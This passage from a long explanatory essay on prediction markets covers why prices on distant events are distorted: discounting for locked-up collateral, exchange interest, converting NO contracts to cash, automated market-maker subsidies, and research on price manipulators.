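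Page and Clemen checked whether traders could have profited from the bias. They looked for patterns in the earlier half of the markets and tested two trading rules on the later half. A simple rule, buying YES above 50 cents and NO below, returned 9.55% on average. A second rule, which followed the earlier prices more closely, returned 5.25%. If a trader's money could have earned 10% elsewhere, the gain from the second rule fell to 2.47%, and at 15% it disappeared. The gain from the simple rule disappeared only at 25%.

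Rates of 15% to 25% are high, but they may be realistic for the people who used the exchange. Page and Clemen point out that a skilled trader who makes 2% on each trade earns more than 10% in five trades, so she gives up a lot by leaving her money in one contract for a year. Somebody who bets for fun also has to stop betting while his money is locked up. If this is right, better traders have less to gain from correcting distant prices.

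They had no good explanation for why political markets were so much worse, though they suggested that more people might be trying to manipulate them.

### Trades that shouldn't have happened

The model fails for prices near zero or a dollar. If money earns 5% elsewhere and a market has a year or more to run, nobody should pay more than 95 cents for either side. Traders on Intrade paid more anyway, and those prices looked fairly well calibrated, although the simulations had predicted the largest errors in that range.

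One possible reason is that only the most patient traders are left at those prices. Page and Clemen didn't find this entirely satisfying, because even a very patient person can put her money in a savings account. They thought it more likely that some traders enjoyed gambling on particular events, or wanted to use the price to send a message to the public. The good calibration may also be partly an illusion, because a contract that costs 98 cents can't be underpriced by more than 2 cents, and that limit shrinks as the price approaches a dollar.

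The model also leaves out people who already hold contracts. Suppose one trader owns a YES contract that she could sell for 97 cents, and another owns a NO contract that he could sell for 3 cents. Together they have a complete set, so they can close their positions against each other at those prices and take back the dollar of collateral without waiting any longer. This trade can make sense for both of them at a price where no newcomer would buy.

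### How much of the bias comes from waiting

Some people overpay for unlikely outcomes even when a market is about to close, and waiting can't be the cause in those cases. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of Polymarket, found that purchases of contracts for less than 10 cents lost money overall, even in markets due to close within a day, a week or a month. When the study gave every market equal weight, however, the average return was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the losses may come mainly from heavily traded markets.

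Maresca tried to isolate the effect of waiting with simulated traders. Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 apiece. They traded for ten rounds on an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. They weren't told the chance, but each saw how often the event had come up in 200 random draws. Some markets were four days from settlement and others were two years away. Over the two years, any cash the traders kept out of the market could earn a guaranteed 8%, or an expected 20% in a riskier investment.

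On average, the final price was 2.05 points away from the true chance with four days to go and 2.77 points away with two years to go. Antweiler's model, adapted to the experiment, had predicted an increase of about 6 points, but the actual increase was only 0.72. The longer wait affected participation much more. The share of their wealth that the agents held in contracts fell from 75% to 17%, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask doubled to 2.7 cents.

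Maresca concludes that earlier work may have greatly overstated the bias. One reason to think so is that the simulated traders had equally good information at both horizons, which real traders don't. But careful investors would probably have produced a larger bias. If YES on a 5% event costs about 8 cents, NO costs about 92 cents and has an expected value of 95 cents. An agent who bought NO at that price could expect to gain about 3% over two years, when a guaranteed 8% was available. People investing their own savings would probably be less willing to accept such a low return. The fall in participation is more convincing, because both models predict it and it appeared even among traders who were willing to accept poor returns.

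### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

If traders demand a return for waiting, it should be possible to measure that return and correct the price for it. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, attempted this with data from Polymarket. They start from the equation

price = probability × discount factor,

where the discount factor is today's value of a dollar that the exchange will pay on the settlement date. It covers more than lost interest. A trader may also worry that the exchange will fail or announce the wrong answer, or that she won't be able to sell if she needs cash.

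The price is known, but the probability and the discount factor aren't. Gebele and Matthes got round this by looking at contracts whose probability was close to 100%, such as NO on whether the Earth is flat, or on whether American inflation would exceed 8.1% in 2025. If nobody doubts the outcome, the gap between the price and a dollar must be the discount. A contract that costs 96 cents with 300 days to go will earn its buyer 4.2%, or 5.1% a year.

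They couldn't inspect every market by hand, so they selected those that ran for at least two weeks and in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped markets in which the price later reversed sharply, along with a type of market that lets traders convert some contracts back into cash early. For each length of time left, they then took the highest prices, assuming these belonged to the most certain outcomes.

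This gave them three estimates of the discount, with averages of 3.1%, 4.4% and 6.9% a year, depending on how far below the highest price they drew the line. The discount was high in the early years, when most of the evidence came from a few markets, and fell from late 2024 as the evidence came from more markets. Before the 2024 election, it rose and fell to some extent with interest rates on AAVE, a cryptocurrency lending service, but its link with American government bonds was weak, so an observer can't correct the price simply by looking up a national interest rate.

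Gebele and Matthes then tested whether their discounts explained the effect of time to settlement. Contracts at 90 cents or more paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by the equivalent of 6.1 cents for each extra year until settlement. Dividing the prices by the estimated discount factors reduced that figure to 3.2, 2.4 or 0.8 cents, depending on the estimate, which are cuts of 48%, 60% and 88%. After the largest cut, the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. To check for overfitting, the researchers also estimated the discounts from four-fifths of the events and applied them to the remaining fifth. The cuts were slightly larger, at 56% to 93%.

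This is good evidence that the discount exists, but the 88% figure is probably too high. It comes from the lowest of the three price lines, the one most likely to include contracts that people still had some doubts about. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any such doubt makes the discount look bigger than it is.

Dropping the markets with sharp reversals also biases the results. A favourite may trade at 92 cents because traders think it has an 8% chance of collapsing. Removing the favourites that did collapse makes all the others seem underpriced, even if prices include no discount for locked-up money. This bias is probably worse over long periods, which give a favourite more time to collapse. The test on the remaining fifth of events doesn't rule it out, because those events had passed through the same filter.

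The correction also changes overall accuracy much less than it changes the effect of the horizon. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced total forecasting error by only 0.6%. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the outcome.

### Where the missing cents go

The equation can't hold for both YES and NO, because their prices have to add up to a dollar. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and the discount factor is 0.95. The discounted value of NO is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 cents, and the discounted value of YES is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 cents. Together they come to only 95 cents.

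The missing 5 cents must therefore be added to one price or the other. If buyers of NO will pay only the fully discounted price of 90.25 cents, YES has to cost 9.75 cents, almost twice the true chance of the event. YES then looks overpriced even though nobody has overestimated the chance.

For the YES price to fall below 9.75 cents, someone would have to pay more than 90.25 cents for NO and accept a poor return. But for NO to trade at 90.25 cents, someone also has to pay 9.75 cents for YES, a terrible investment for anyone who plans to hold it. The discount explains why sensible people don't correct the price, but not why anyone buys YES.

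### The market on Christ's return

In March 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. The price of YES peaked at 5 cents, then settled at around 3. Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), written three days after the market opened, points out that pushing the price down to 1 cent would have required locking up more than a million dollars until the end of the year for a return of about 1%, which was less than Treasury bonds paid.

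Neyman was puzzled that anyone bought YES. A few buyers might have been sincere believers, or have wanted a good story to tell. Others might have thought the exchange would announce the wrong answer. He didn't think any of these reasons explained why several people had staked hundreds of dollars. He preferred a theory from his friend Jesse Richardson, who traded on the site, that the buyers expected NO holders to need their money back before the end of the year.

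Suppose one trader buys YES for 3 cents and another buys the matching NO for 97. In November, a contract on Zohran Mamdani winning the New York mayoral election costs 70 cents, and the second trader thinks it is worth 85. If he sells his NO contract for 95 cents, he loses 2 cents, but he can expect to gain about 20 by putting the money on Mamdani. The first trader can then sell her YES contract for 5 cents and make a profit of two-thirds, even though both traders knew that YES would lose if held to the end.

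Something similar happened during the 2024 US election. In late October, Polymarket prices implied about a 0.3% chance that Kamala Harris would win Kentucky, and about the same chance that Donald Trump would win Massachusetts. On election day both prices rose to about 1.5%. Neyman attributes this to people who had bet against these outcomes and urgently wanted cash for other bets on the election. Anyone who had bought at 0.3 cents could sell for five times as much, though Harris's real chance of winning Kentucky was about 0.1%.

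A weakness of the theory is that if the price of YES reflected only interest, it would fall as the year went on. At 4% a year, it would be about 3 cents with nine months to go and 1 cent with three. A buyer of YES would therefore lose money every month unless the demand for cash rose enough to make up for it, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Neyman's post. Another reader relayed a well-known trader's claim that he knew the largest holders of YES and that the theory was part of the explanation. The trader attributed the rest to payments that Polymarket makes to people who post orders. When a price is below 10 cents or above 90, traders have to post orders on both sides to qualify, so some of them bid for YES without wanting it. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how much of the price was due to either motive.

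The market settled as NO. People had staked $3.3 million on it, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Those who had bought NO in April earned the 5.5%, slightly more than Treasury bills would have paid them. That would be a good return on a risk-free bet, but it is modest for trusting a cryptocurrency exchange with the money for nine months.

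A price of 3% on an event that almost nobody expects is a small error in absolute terms, but errors can be much larger over longer periods for the same reason. If traders wanted to earn 5% a year and the question were whether Christ would return within ten years, YES could cost as much as 39 cents before even someone certain that he wouldn't return would buy NO.

Polymarket opened a new market for 2026, and YES again traded at about 3 cents. In early February it rose to 4.7 cents. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) traced the rise to a second market, which would pay out if the odds in the first passed 5% by 17 February. People who had bet that they would were buying YES in the first market to push its price up.

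## Paying traders to wait: interest, invested stakes and released collateral

A NO contract on Christ's return cost 97 cents because few people wanted to leave their money idle for nine months to gain 3 cents. More people might have bought it if the money had earned something in the meantime, or if the exchange had returned part of it early. Exchanges now do both in some markets. Hanson's original proposal went further by holding the stakes themselves in an asset that grows.

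### Stakes that grow

Hanson described contracts that pay "X if A", where A is one possible answer and X can be a bond, a share or almost any other asset instead of dollars. Suppose someone takes a share in an investment fund to a bank, which splits it into two contracts. One pays the share if the world in 2050 is more than two degrees warmer, and the other pays the share if it isn't. Anyone who owns both contracts can exchange them for the share. Otherwise, the bank keeps the share until 2050, and the winner receives it with 24 years of growth.

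Prices in such a market are fractions of a share. If YES costs p of a share and the share grows by a factor of b before settlement, a trader can either keep her p of a share, which will grow to pb, or buy YES, which will be worth b with probability q. She buys if

qb > pb,

which simplifies to q > p. The cost of waiting cancels out, and so does the no-trade region. Nobody has to subsidise this, because the return comes from the companies in the fund.

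The no-trade region returns for traders who can earn more than the fund. If a trader's money would grow by a factor of b in the fund and c elsewhere, the region is c/b − 1 wide. If the fund earns 7% a year and the trader can earn 10%, the region is 32 percentage points wide over ten years. That is still wide, but if the stakes earned nothing, she wouldn't trade at 50 cents whatever she believed.

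Another difficulty is that traders want different investments. Someone who keeps her savings in government bonds would have to accept stock market risk to bet on the climate. Antweiler recommends that the operator invest the cash in a diversified portfolio whose returns reflect traders' differing attitudes to risk. But suiting everybody is hard because the winner takes both sides' stakes. If the buyer of YES chose shares and the buyer of NO chose bonds, the winner would end up with some of each.

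Hanson would have let markets staked in different assets run side by side, and expected traders to settle on one or a few. He also saw that over a century the choice of asset could affect a trader's wealth far more than being right about the question. He suggested a fund holding a little of everything in the world as the standard. A newer option is collateral that earns a return. Gebele and Matthes give the example of the True Yield Dollar, a digital token from the exchange TrueO. It gives traders a stable unit while the investments backing it earn a yield, but traders also depend on those investments.

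Warren Buffett and the fund manager Protégé Partners made a ten-year bet on whether an index fund of large American companies would beat a selection of hedge funds, and they invested the stakes in the meantime. According to Buffett's letter to shareholders for 2017, they first bought government bonds that would together be worth $1 million when the bet ended. Interest rates then fell, and the bonds rose so much in price that they had little left to earn, so the two sides sold them and bought shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Buffett won, and his chosen charity received about $2.2 million.

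### When the asset depends on the answer

The move into Berkshire shares linked the value of the prize to the outcome of the bet. A stock market crash would have made the hedge funds more likely to win, but it would probably also have reduced the prize for their side.

A link like this distorts the market price. Suppose a share in the fund will be worth $60 in 2050 if warming passes two degrees and $100 if it doesn't, and everyone puts the chance of passing two degrees at 40%. On average, the YES contract is worth 0.4 × $60, or $24, and the NO contract is worth 0.6 × $100, or $60. YES therefore costs 24/84 of a share, which an observer would read as a 29% chance.

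In general, if the asset will be worth x when the answer is yes and y when it is no,

price = qx / (qx + (1 − q)y).

The price equals q only if x and y are the same. Hanson accepted that the price would be independent of the asset only when the asset's performance was unrelated to the claim. For example, the mass of the neutrino probably doesn't affect share prices, but the climate in 2050 might.

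A second market with a different asset would help to measure the distortion. If the bond version of the question traded at 40%, its odds would be 2 to 3, compared with 2 to 5 in the share version. Dividing the share odds by the bond odds gives 0.6, the ratio of the fund's value after strong warming to its value otherwise. This correction works only if the answer doesn't affect the value of the bonds. It also needs enough traders for two markets, and the question may not attract enough for one.

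### Interest from the exchange

Paying interest on contracts is simpler, and three large platforms do it. Kalshi began on 10 October 2024 with a rate of 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions, which it announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. The rate has since fallen to 3.50%, according to Kalshi's terms. To qualify, users have to be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250 over the month. Interest accrues daily, with positions valued at their last traded prices.

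Interactive Brokers sells contracts from the exchange ForecastEx, which pays interest on them called an incentive coupon. The broker gives the annual rate as 3.13%, calculated on each day's closing price. It also charges a cent per contract. On a contract that costs 50 cents, it takes nearly eight months of interest to earn that cent back.

Polymarket pays only on markets it selects. In spring 2026, the rate was 4.00% and Polymarket listed 13 eligible events: the 2028 American presidential election and its nominations, the 2026 midterms, whether five named leaders would leave office before 2027, and a ceasefire in Ukraine before 2027. None ran beyond 2028 or was about science. Polymarket funds the payments from its own treasury and reserves the right to cap the total.

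A rate of 3.5% makes a large difference to a patient trader. Suppose she could earn 5% elsewhere, the price stays the same until settlement, and she invests each interest payment at 5%. The interest then covers 70% (3.5/5) of what she gives up by waiting, and the no-trade region shrinks by the same proportion. In a ten-year market at 50 cents, she would trade if she put the chance below 41% or above 59%, compared with 19% and 81% without interest. In a market on 2050 at the same price, she would never trade without interest, but with it she would trade if her estimate were below 17% or above 83%.

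For a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere, the same interest covers only 35% of the loss, and a ten-year market at 50 cents still gives her no reason to trade. She may find a better rate on Kalshi itself, which is temporarily offering 7% on the money behind positions in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of something like Bitcoin or gold and have no end date.

In *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), a developer at the play-money site PlayMoney doubted that interest would attract long-term forecasts. Interactive Brokers then paid half a percentage point less than the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, and the developer estimated that a trader would still need an advantage of about 20% over ten years. The half-point gap accounts for only about 5%, so most of the 20% must come from comparing the contracts with investments that pay more than cash.

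All three platforms can change their interest rates at any time, so someone who buys a contract on 2050 has no promise of interest beyond the near future.

### Market value and the sum paid

None of the three platforms pays interest on what a trader originally spent. Interactive Brokers explains that if a trader buys a contract at 50 cents and it closes at 70 cents the next day, the coupon is based on 70 cents. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, so she earns interest on $250 instead of $500. At 3.5%, her annual interest falls from $17.50 to $8.75.

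Maresca counts it as a disadvantage that the interest varies with the share price, whereas Treasury bills pay a steady return on the sum invested. This does add risk, but it is also a sensible way to compensate traders for waiting. If the price falls to 25 cents, a trader with 1,000 shares could free only $250 by selling, so that is all the money she gives up by staying in the market. The operator's total interest bill doesn't depend on the price, because when the interest on YES falls, the interest on NO rises by the same amount.

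Traders who are right too early lose under this arrangement. If Wegener had bought at 20 cents and the price had then fallen to 5 cents for thirty years, he would have earned three-quarters less interest.

Traders with no opinion about the answer also earn interest. In Polymarket's own example, a trader holds 30,000 YES contracts at 53 cents and 10,000 NO contracts at 45 cents, and earns 4% a year on the full $20,400, even though she could have turned 10,000 YES-NO pairs back into cash. Gebele and Matthes worry that these pairs, called complete sets, offer a nearly safe 4% in the markets that pay interest. Traders might then demand a higher return in Polymarket's other markets, which would make prices there worse. Gebele and Matthes haven't yet seen this clearly in the data.

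### Testing interest on simulated traders

In 200 sessions of Maresca's experiment, the ten GPT-5.2 traders earned interest on their contracts at the same rate as on the safe investment, which was 8% over two years and close to nothing over four days. The experiment's markets without interest had a smaller bias than the theory predicts.

| Average result at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
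|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |
| Gap between best bid and best ask (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Trading volume per session | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

Paying interest reduced the extra error from the longer wait from 0.72 percentage points to 0.12. Traders also put more than three times as much of their wealth into two-year contracts as they did without interest. They still invested less than in the four-day markets, probably because the interest matched the return on the safe investment but not on the riskier one.

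The rise in participation is much better established than the 83% figure. Maresca's main results use the last traded price. With the midpoint between the best bid and best ask instead, neither the effect of the wait on the final error nor the improvement from interest is statistically significant. Interest also did little to narrow the final gap between bids and asks, which remained about twice as wide as in the four-day markets.

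Simulated traders may not behave like people. Maresca cites a study in which markets of language models priced assets more rationally than human markets and had smaller bubbles. Maresca also instructed half of the simulated traders to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one, leaving out low tolerance because traders who had it in trial runs put most or all of their money elsewhere. Many real savers are cautious, and interest might not persuade them to trade.

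The experiment also does not test the main risk of paying interest on market value, which is that the price might fall during the two years, as it could on Kalshi. All ten rounds of trading took place at the start, and traders received their interest as soon as trading ended, based on the price at that moment.

Evidence from real exchanges is limited. Gebele and Matthes found that the highest prices on Kalshi were closer to a dollar at most horizons than those in ordinary two-sided markets on Polymarket. Interest may explain this by making traders more willing to wait, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees, questions and ways of deciding the answer. Kalshi's interest policy is only about two years old, so very few settled markets can have offered interest for longer than that.

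Page and Clemen noted that Intrade, an older exchange, paid interest on large balances, yet the bias in its distant prices persisted. This gives some reason to doubt that interest corrects the bias, though it isn't a full test because small accounts earned no interest. But traders with large accounts were best able to correct the prices. If they wanted returns of 15% or more, as Page and Clemen suspected of skilled traders, a few per cent of interest wouldn't have persuaded them to trade distant contracts.

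### Converting NO contracts into cash

An exchange can also shorten the wait by returning collateral it no longer needs. Polymarket does this in many events where exactly one of several outcomes will happen. For example, in an election with three candidates, A, B and C, each candidate has a YES and a NO contract. A trader who thinks C will win buys NO on A and NO on B.

| Winner | NO on A pays | NO on B pays | Total |
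|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 |

She will receive at least one dollar whoever wins, and a second dollar if C wins. This is the same as having a dollar in cash and a YES contract on C. Polymarket lets her exchange the two NO contracts for that, less any fee, and she can spend the dollar immediately.

The exchange takes no risk by paying her early. Before the conversion, it held two dollars, one for the pair of contracts on A and one for the pair on B. Afterwards, the only contracts left are one YES on each candidate. Only one of these can win, so one dollar is enough to cover them all. In general, m NO contracts on different outcomes convert into m − 1 dollars and a YES contract on each of the remaining outcomes.

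This reduces the discount for waiting. Let D be the discount factor, and suppose that the m outcomes have almost no chance of happening. The trader gets m − 1 dollars now and contracts worth D, so the average price of her NO contracts should be

((m − 1) + D)/m = 1 − (1 − D)/m.

If D is 0.96, an almost certain NO contract in an ordinary market costs 96 cents. With three candidates, two of whom have no chance, NO on each of those two costs 98 cents. With eight candidates, seven of whom have no chance, NO on each of the seven costs 99.4 cents.

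Gebele and Matthes found roughly this pattern on Polymarket. At most horizons, the highest prices were closer to a dollar in markets with conversion than in those without. They were also higher in events with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five, especially when settlement was far off. Part of this difference may have another cause, since an event with eight candidates is likely to include more people with no chance of winning. But the formula follows from what the contracts pay, so conversion should have some such effect.

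The favourite's price doesn't improve. In the three-candidate example, YES on C still costs 96 cents even if C is certain to win, and YES on A and on B cost 2 cents each. The 4 cents that would all go to one side in an ordinary market are split between the two outsiders. With eight candidates, each outsider is overpriced by only about half a cent, which helps anyone reading the odds on outsiders, but the last dollar of collateral stays locked until settlement.

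Under the formula, one NO contract converts into zero dollars, so conversion is no use for a plain yes-or-no question, such as whether the virus that causes Covid-19 escaped during research. An operator could divide warming in 2050 into several ranges instead of asking about a single threshold. Traders could then correct the odds on the extreme ranges without locking up a dollar for each, though anyone who backed the most likely range would still have to wait for settlement.

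Fees make conversion less attractive, but the effect is smaller when settlement is further away. Polymarket extended its trading fees to politics markets in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. For a contract that costs 99 cents, Gebele and Matthes put the fee at about 0.04 cents. They also considered a 1% fee on the conversion itself. In an event with eight outcomes, that would add about one percentage point to the annual return traders require with a year to go, but a tenth of a point with ten years to go.

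Polymarket pays 4% on several events with many candidates, such as the presidential nominations. Gebele and Matthes argue that the payments are least needed there, because conversion already frees much of the collateral. They would do more good in markets where all the collateral is locked.

### Loans and margin

A trader who needs cash could also borrow against her contracts. The exchange still holds the full dollar of collateral, but the lender's money is tied up instead of hers. This helps if the lender is more patient than she is. For example, a bank that is content with 5% could lend to a trader who expects to make 20% on her next few bets, and both would gain.

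The lender's main problem is that a contract can become worthless. Suppose a trader borrows 80 cents for a year against a NO contract that costs 90, the question will settle at the end of the year, and the event has a 5% chance. If the event happens and the lender can't recover the money from anything else she owns, he loses the whole loan. To earn 5% on average, he has to charge an interest rate i such that

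0.95 × (1 + i) = 1.05,

which makes i about 10.5%. A trader who could earn only 5% elsewhere would lose by borrowing at that rate.

Lenders who take shares as collateral limit this risk by selling the shares when the price drops. The same method would often work on a slow question, where the price may move by only a fraction of a cent a day. It would fail if a decisive document about the origin of Covid-19 appeared overnight and the NO contract fell from 90 cents to 5 before the lender could sell. In a market with few traders, even a moderate fall might leave the lender without a buyer.

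Margin trading reduces the collateral traders must put up. Suppose that YES costs 40 cents and NO costs 60, and the exchange asks each buyer for only half. It then holds 50 cents. If YES wins, its buyer should get back the 20 cents he put up plus a profit of 60, so the exchange has to collect another 30 cents from the buyer of NO. If she can't pay, either the exchange or the winner takes the loss. Full collateral avoids this problem, which is especially valuable over decades because a trader may go bankrupt or die before the market settles.

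Futures exchanges reduce the danger by collecting losses every day as prices move. A buyer of YES whose contract falls from 40 cents to 35 has to pay 5 cents at once, or the exchange closes her position. This protects the other side against gradual changes, but not against a sudden jump. She also has to keep finding cash for as long as other traders disagree with her. Hanson warned that in a slow market somebody might push the price one way and hold it there, hoping that others would give up and sell at a loss. A trader who is sure of her view can wait this out if she has posted full collateral, but on margin she may have to sell even if she turns out to be right.

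## Thin markets, subsidies and attempts to move the price

Paying interest makes traders less reluctant to enter a long-dated market, but they still need a reason to trade. Most of the money in large financial markets belongs to people who aren't trying to correct prices. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides market participants into savers, gamblers and "sharps", professionals who make their living from other people's mistakes, and argues that none of these groups has much use for most prediction markets.

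Savers buy shares because companies tend to grow. A prediction market contract only moves money from the loser to the winner, less fees, so it is no use to someone with no opinion about the answer. Paying interest on the contract changes little, because savers can earn interest in a savings account without making a bet.

Gamblers want a quick result. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples, where no player ranked higher than 87th in the world. Even in the 2020 American presidential election, 42% of the betting volume before the vote came in the final week.

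Sharps, the skilled traders who seek to profit from knowing more than others, go where the savers and gamblers are. A 1% advantage in a billion-dollar market is worth more than a 10% advantage in a $50 million market. If only sharps trade, each has to wonder what the others know, and it may be safest to refuse any offer.

Some people also trade to insure themselves, as a farmer does by selling corn futures, but they too mostly want protection against near-term risks. Works in Progress cites options on the S&P 500, an American share index. Millions of those contracts were due to expire within a week, but fewer than 200 had traded for the most distant date, about two and a half years away. A contract on the climate of 2050 would also be poor insurance, because it would pay every holder the same dollar if the world passed two degrees of warming, whereas a hotel owner's losses would depend on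 storms on one stretch of coast.

Americans now trade more than $25 billion of these contracts a year, which makes the essay's pessimism about the whole industry look dated. But most of that trading is on sport, as one would expect from the essay's account of gamblers.

A shortage of traders also tends to last. Hanson noted that traders prefer busy markets, so a market that people expect to be quiet will probably stay quiet. He thought quiet markets had some advantages, because they are good places to find bargains and a single sensible person can stop a bubble in one.

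### What it costs to trade

A trader who plans to resell has to pay the gap between the best bid and the best ask. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured this gap in 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. It was typically 4% of the price (about 2 cents) for contracts between 40 and 60 cents, and 18% for contracts below 10 cents (nearly a cent on a 5-cent contract).

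A two-cent gap between the bid and the ask is large on a slow question. If a trader buys a ten-year contract at 50 cents and values it at 60, she can expect to gain only two cents in two years, assuming news arrives steadily. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid would cancel that gain.

Dubach also counted the orders waiting at the ten best prices on each side. Markets further from settlement had more orders waiting, seemingly contradicting the idea that distant questions have thin markets, but the pattern disappeared once Dubach allowed for each market's subject, age, price and trading volume. A distant settlement date alone may therefore not deter people from posting orders.

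This is weak evidence about questions that take decades. About 58% of the markets were on cryptocurrency and 24% on sport. Dubach drew most of the sample at random from markets with at least 100 trades in four weeks, which would exclude a rarely traded question about 2050. In Maresca's simulation, where the question and the traders' information stayed the same, the gap widened when settlement was two years away.

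A quiet market may also depend on very few people. The typical market in Dubach's sample had the equivalent of 32 equally active dealers, but the most concentrated had only about three. If a major dealer in such a market stopped trading, anyone who had counted on reselling would have trouble finding a buyer.

### Hiring someone to lose

A sponsor who wants a price on an unpopular question can pay to attract traders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), who has run prediction markets, argues that traders come when they expect somebody else to lose money, and that a sponsor can choose to be the one who loses it.

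Paying people for each trade is risky because they can collect the money by trading with themselves. Dubach found signs of such trades even though no sponsor was paying for them. The suspected trades made up about 1% of trading in the typical market and 22% in the worst, but the method catches only the simplest cases. For quiet markets, Mowshowitz prefers a "dumb" dealer that always buys and sells by a rule everybody knows.

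Hanson's original proposal included an automated market maker, a program that trades contracts at prices that depend only on those it has already bought and sold. A sponsor who funds one gives money only to people who move the price towards the final verdict. Hanson later published a formula for setting its prices, the logarithmic market scoring rule.

The program keeps count of the YES contracts it has sold, y, and the NO contracts it has sold, n. From these it calculates

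C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number that the sponsor chooses. A buyer pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of the next small fraction of a YES contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A YES contract costs 50 cents before anybody has traded, and its price rises as people buy YES. The larger b is, the more contracts they have to buy to move the price.

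The sponsor can lose no more than b ln 2. C starts at b ln 2, so by settlement traders have paid the program C − b ln 2. If the answer is yes, the program pays out y dollars, which is always less than C. The same reasoning applies if the answer is no. With b at 100, the maximum loss is $69.31. Opening the market at a more extreme price raises this maximum. If the sponsor starts it at 5% and the event happens, the loss can reach b ln 20, or about $300.

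Suppose b is 100, the price is 50 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 70%. She buys YES until the price reaches 70 cents, because every contract up to that point costs less than she thinks it is worth. She pays 100 ln(5/3), or $51.08, for 84.73 contracts. She expects to receive 70% of $84.73, or $59.31, so her expected gain is $8.23. That is a 16% return, which would be excellent over a month but is only about 1.5% a year over ten years.

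| b | Sponsor's maximum loss | Cost of moving the price from 50% to 70% | Trader's expected gain | Expected return per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $69 | $51 | $8 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | $693 | $511 | $82 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | $6,931 | $5,108 | $823 | 1.5% |

A larger subsidy increases the trader's gain and her outlay by the same factor, so her rate of return stays the same. Even her first contract, which costs 50 cents and is worth 70 to her, returns only 3.4% a year. If she could earn 5% elsewhere and had to hold to the end, she wouldn't buy any contracts, however large the subsidy. The price would stay at 50%, where the program started it, and an observer could easily mistake the sponsor's opening guess for the traders' opinion.

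A larger b does help to pay for research. Suppose that a $500 study would show a scientist whether the chance is 70% or 30%. At a b of 1,000, she can expect to make $82 by trading on the result, so the study isn't worth doing. At a b of 10,000, she can expect to make $823, whichever of the two chances the study shows.

But to collect that money soon, she has to sell her contracts to other traders. She can't profit by selling them straight back to the program, because her sales would move the price back down through the same steps and return exactly the $5,108 she paid. If the study convinces other traders that the chance is 70%, they may buy from her at 70 cents. But they expect no profit at that price, so they need some other reason to hold the contracts for the rest of the ten years.

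The sponsor therefore has to address the long wait separately, for example by paying interest. Compensating the scientist at 5% a year for ten years would cost $3,212, nearly four times what she expects to make from her research. Returns from investing the collateral could cover much of this.

### The case for welcoming manipulators

If traders can correct a market's price with little money, a manipulator can distort it just as cheaply. With b at 100, a campaigner can raise the price from 50% to 70% for $51. On a disputed question, some people would gladly pay much more than that to move the price in their favour. The journalist Matthew Yglesias raised this objection to markets on climate change, arguing that coal and oil companies could afford to lose money in them if it weakened support for clean energy laws.

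Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that such companies would make the price more accurate. A manipulator trades for reasons unrelated to the answer, so on average he loses money to traders who know more about it. The chance to win his money attracts more such traders and gives them a reason to do more research.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this formally in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. The manipulator in their model cares about profit but also wants the price to be close to his own target. Other traders know he may be there, but they don't know his target.

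If other traders expect a coal company to sell about 1,000 contracts to keep a price down, they can ignore sales of that size. If it sells 1,500, the price ends up too low, and if it sells only 500, too high. These errors cancel out on average, so in the model the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. When the target is less predictable, informed traders can earn more by correcting the errors, which can make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

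The argument is about averages, and Hanson accepted that a particular trade can still mislead. If other traders think the coal company may know something and underestimate how much it wants a low price, its sales will push the price down. The argument also depends on informed traders having enough money to bet against the company.

Hanson's 1990 paper includes a story about an attempt to move a price. A laboratory finds that peanut butter is more deadly than most pesticides, and the price of a contract on the claim rises. A food company wants to bring the price back down. If the company bets alone, it will lose money with no obvious limit. Its own employees may know that it is bluffing and bet against it anonymously, and once word gets out, other investors will join them. The company gives up and starts work on a safer peanut butter.

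### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in an experiment published in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders that one of the wrong amounts was wrong, and told the other half about the other, so together the traders knew the answer. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The other traders allowed for this incentive to push the price up, and the manipulation failed.

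The test was fairly easy for the market because everybody knew the manipulators wanted to raise the price. The manipulators also bore their own trading losses, and each could hope that the others would spend the money needed to raise it.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) later ran a much harder test in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. They gave eight traders private clues, each right two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 100 or nothing. A separate group of volunteers, the forecasters, watched the trading and bet money on the answer.

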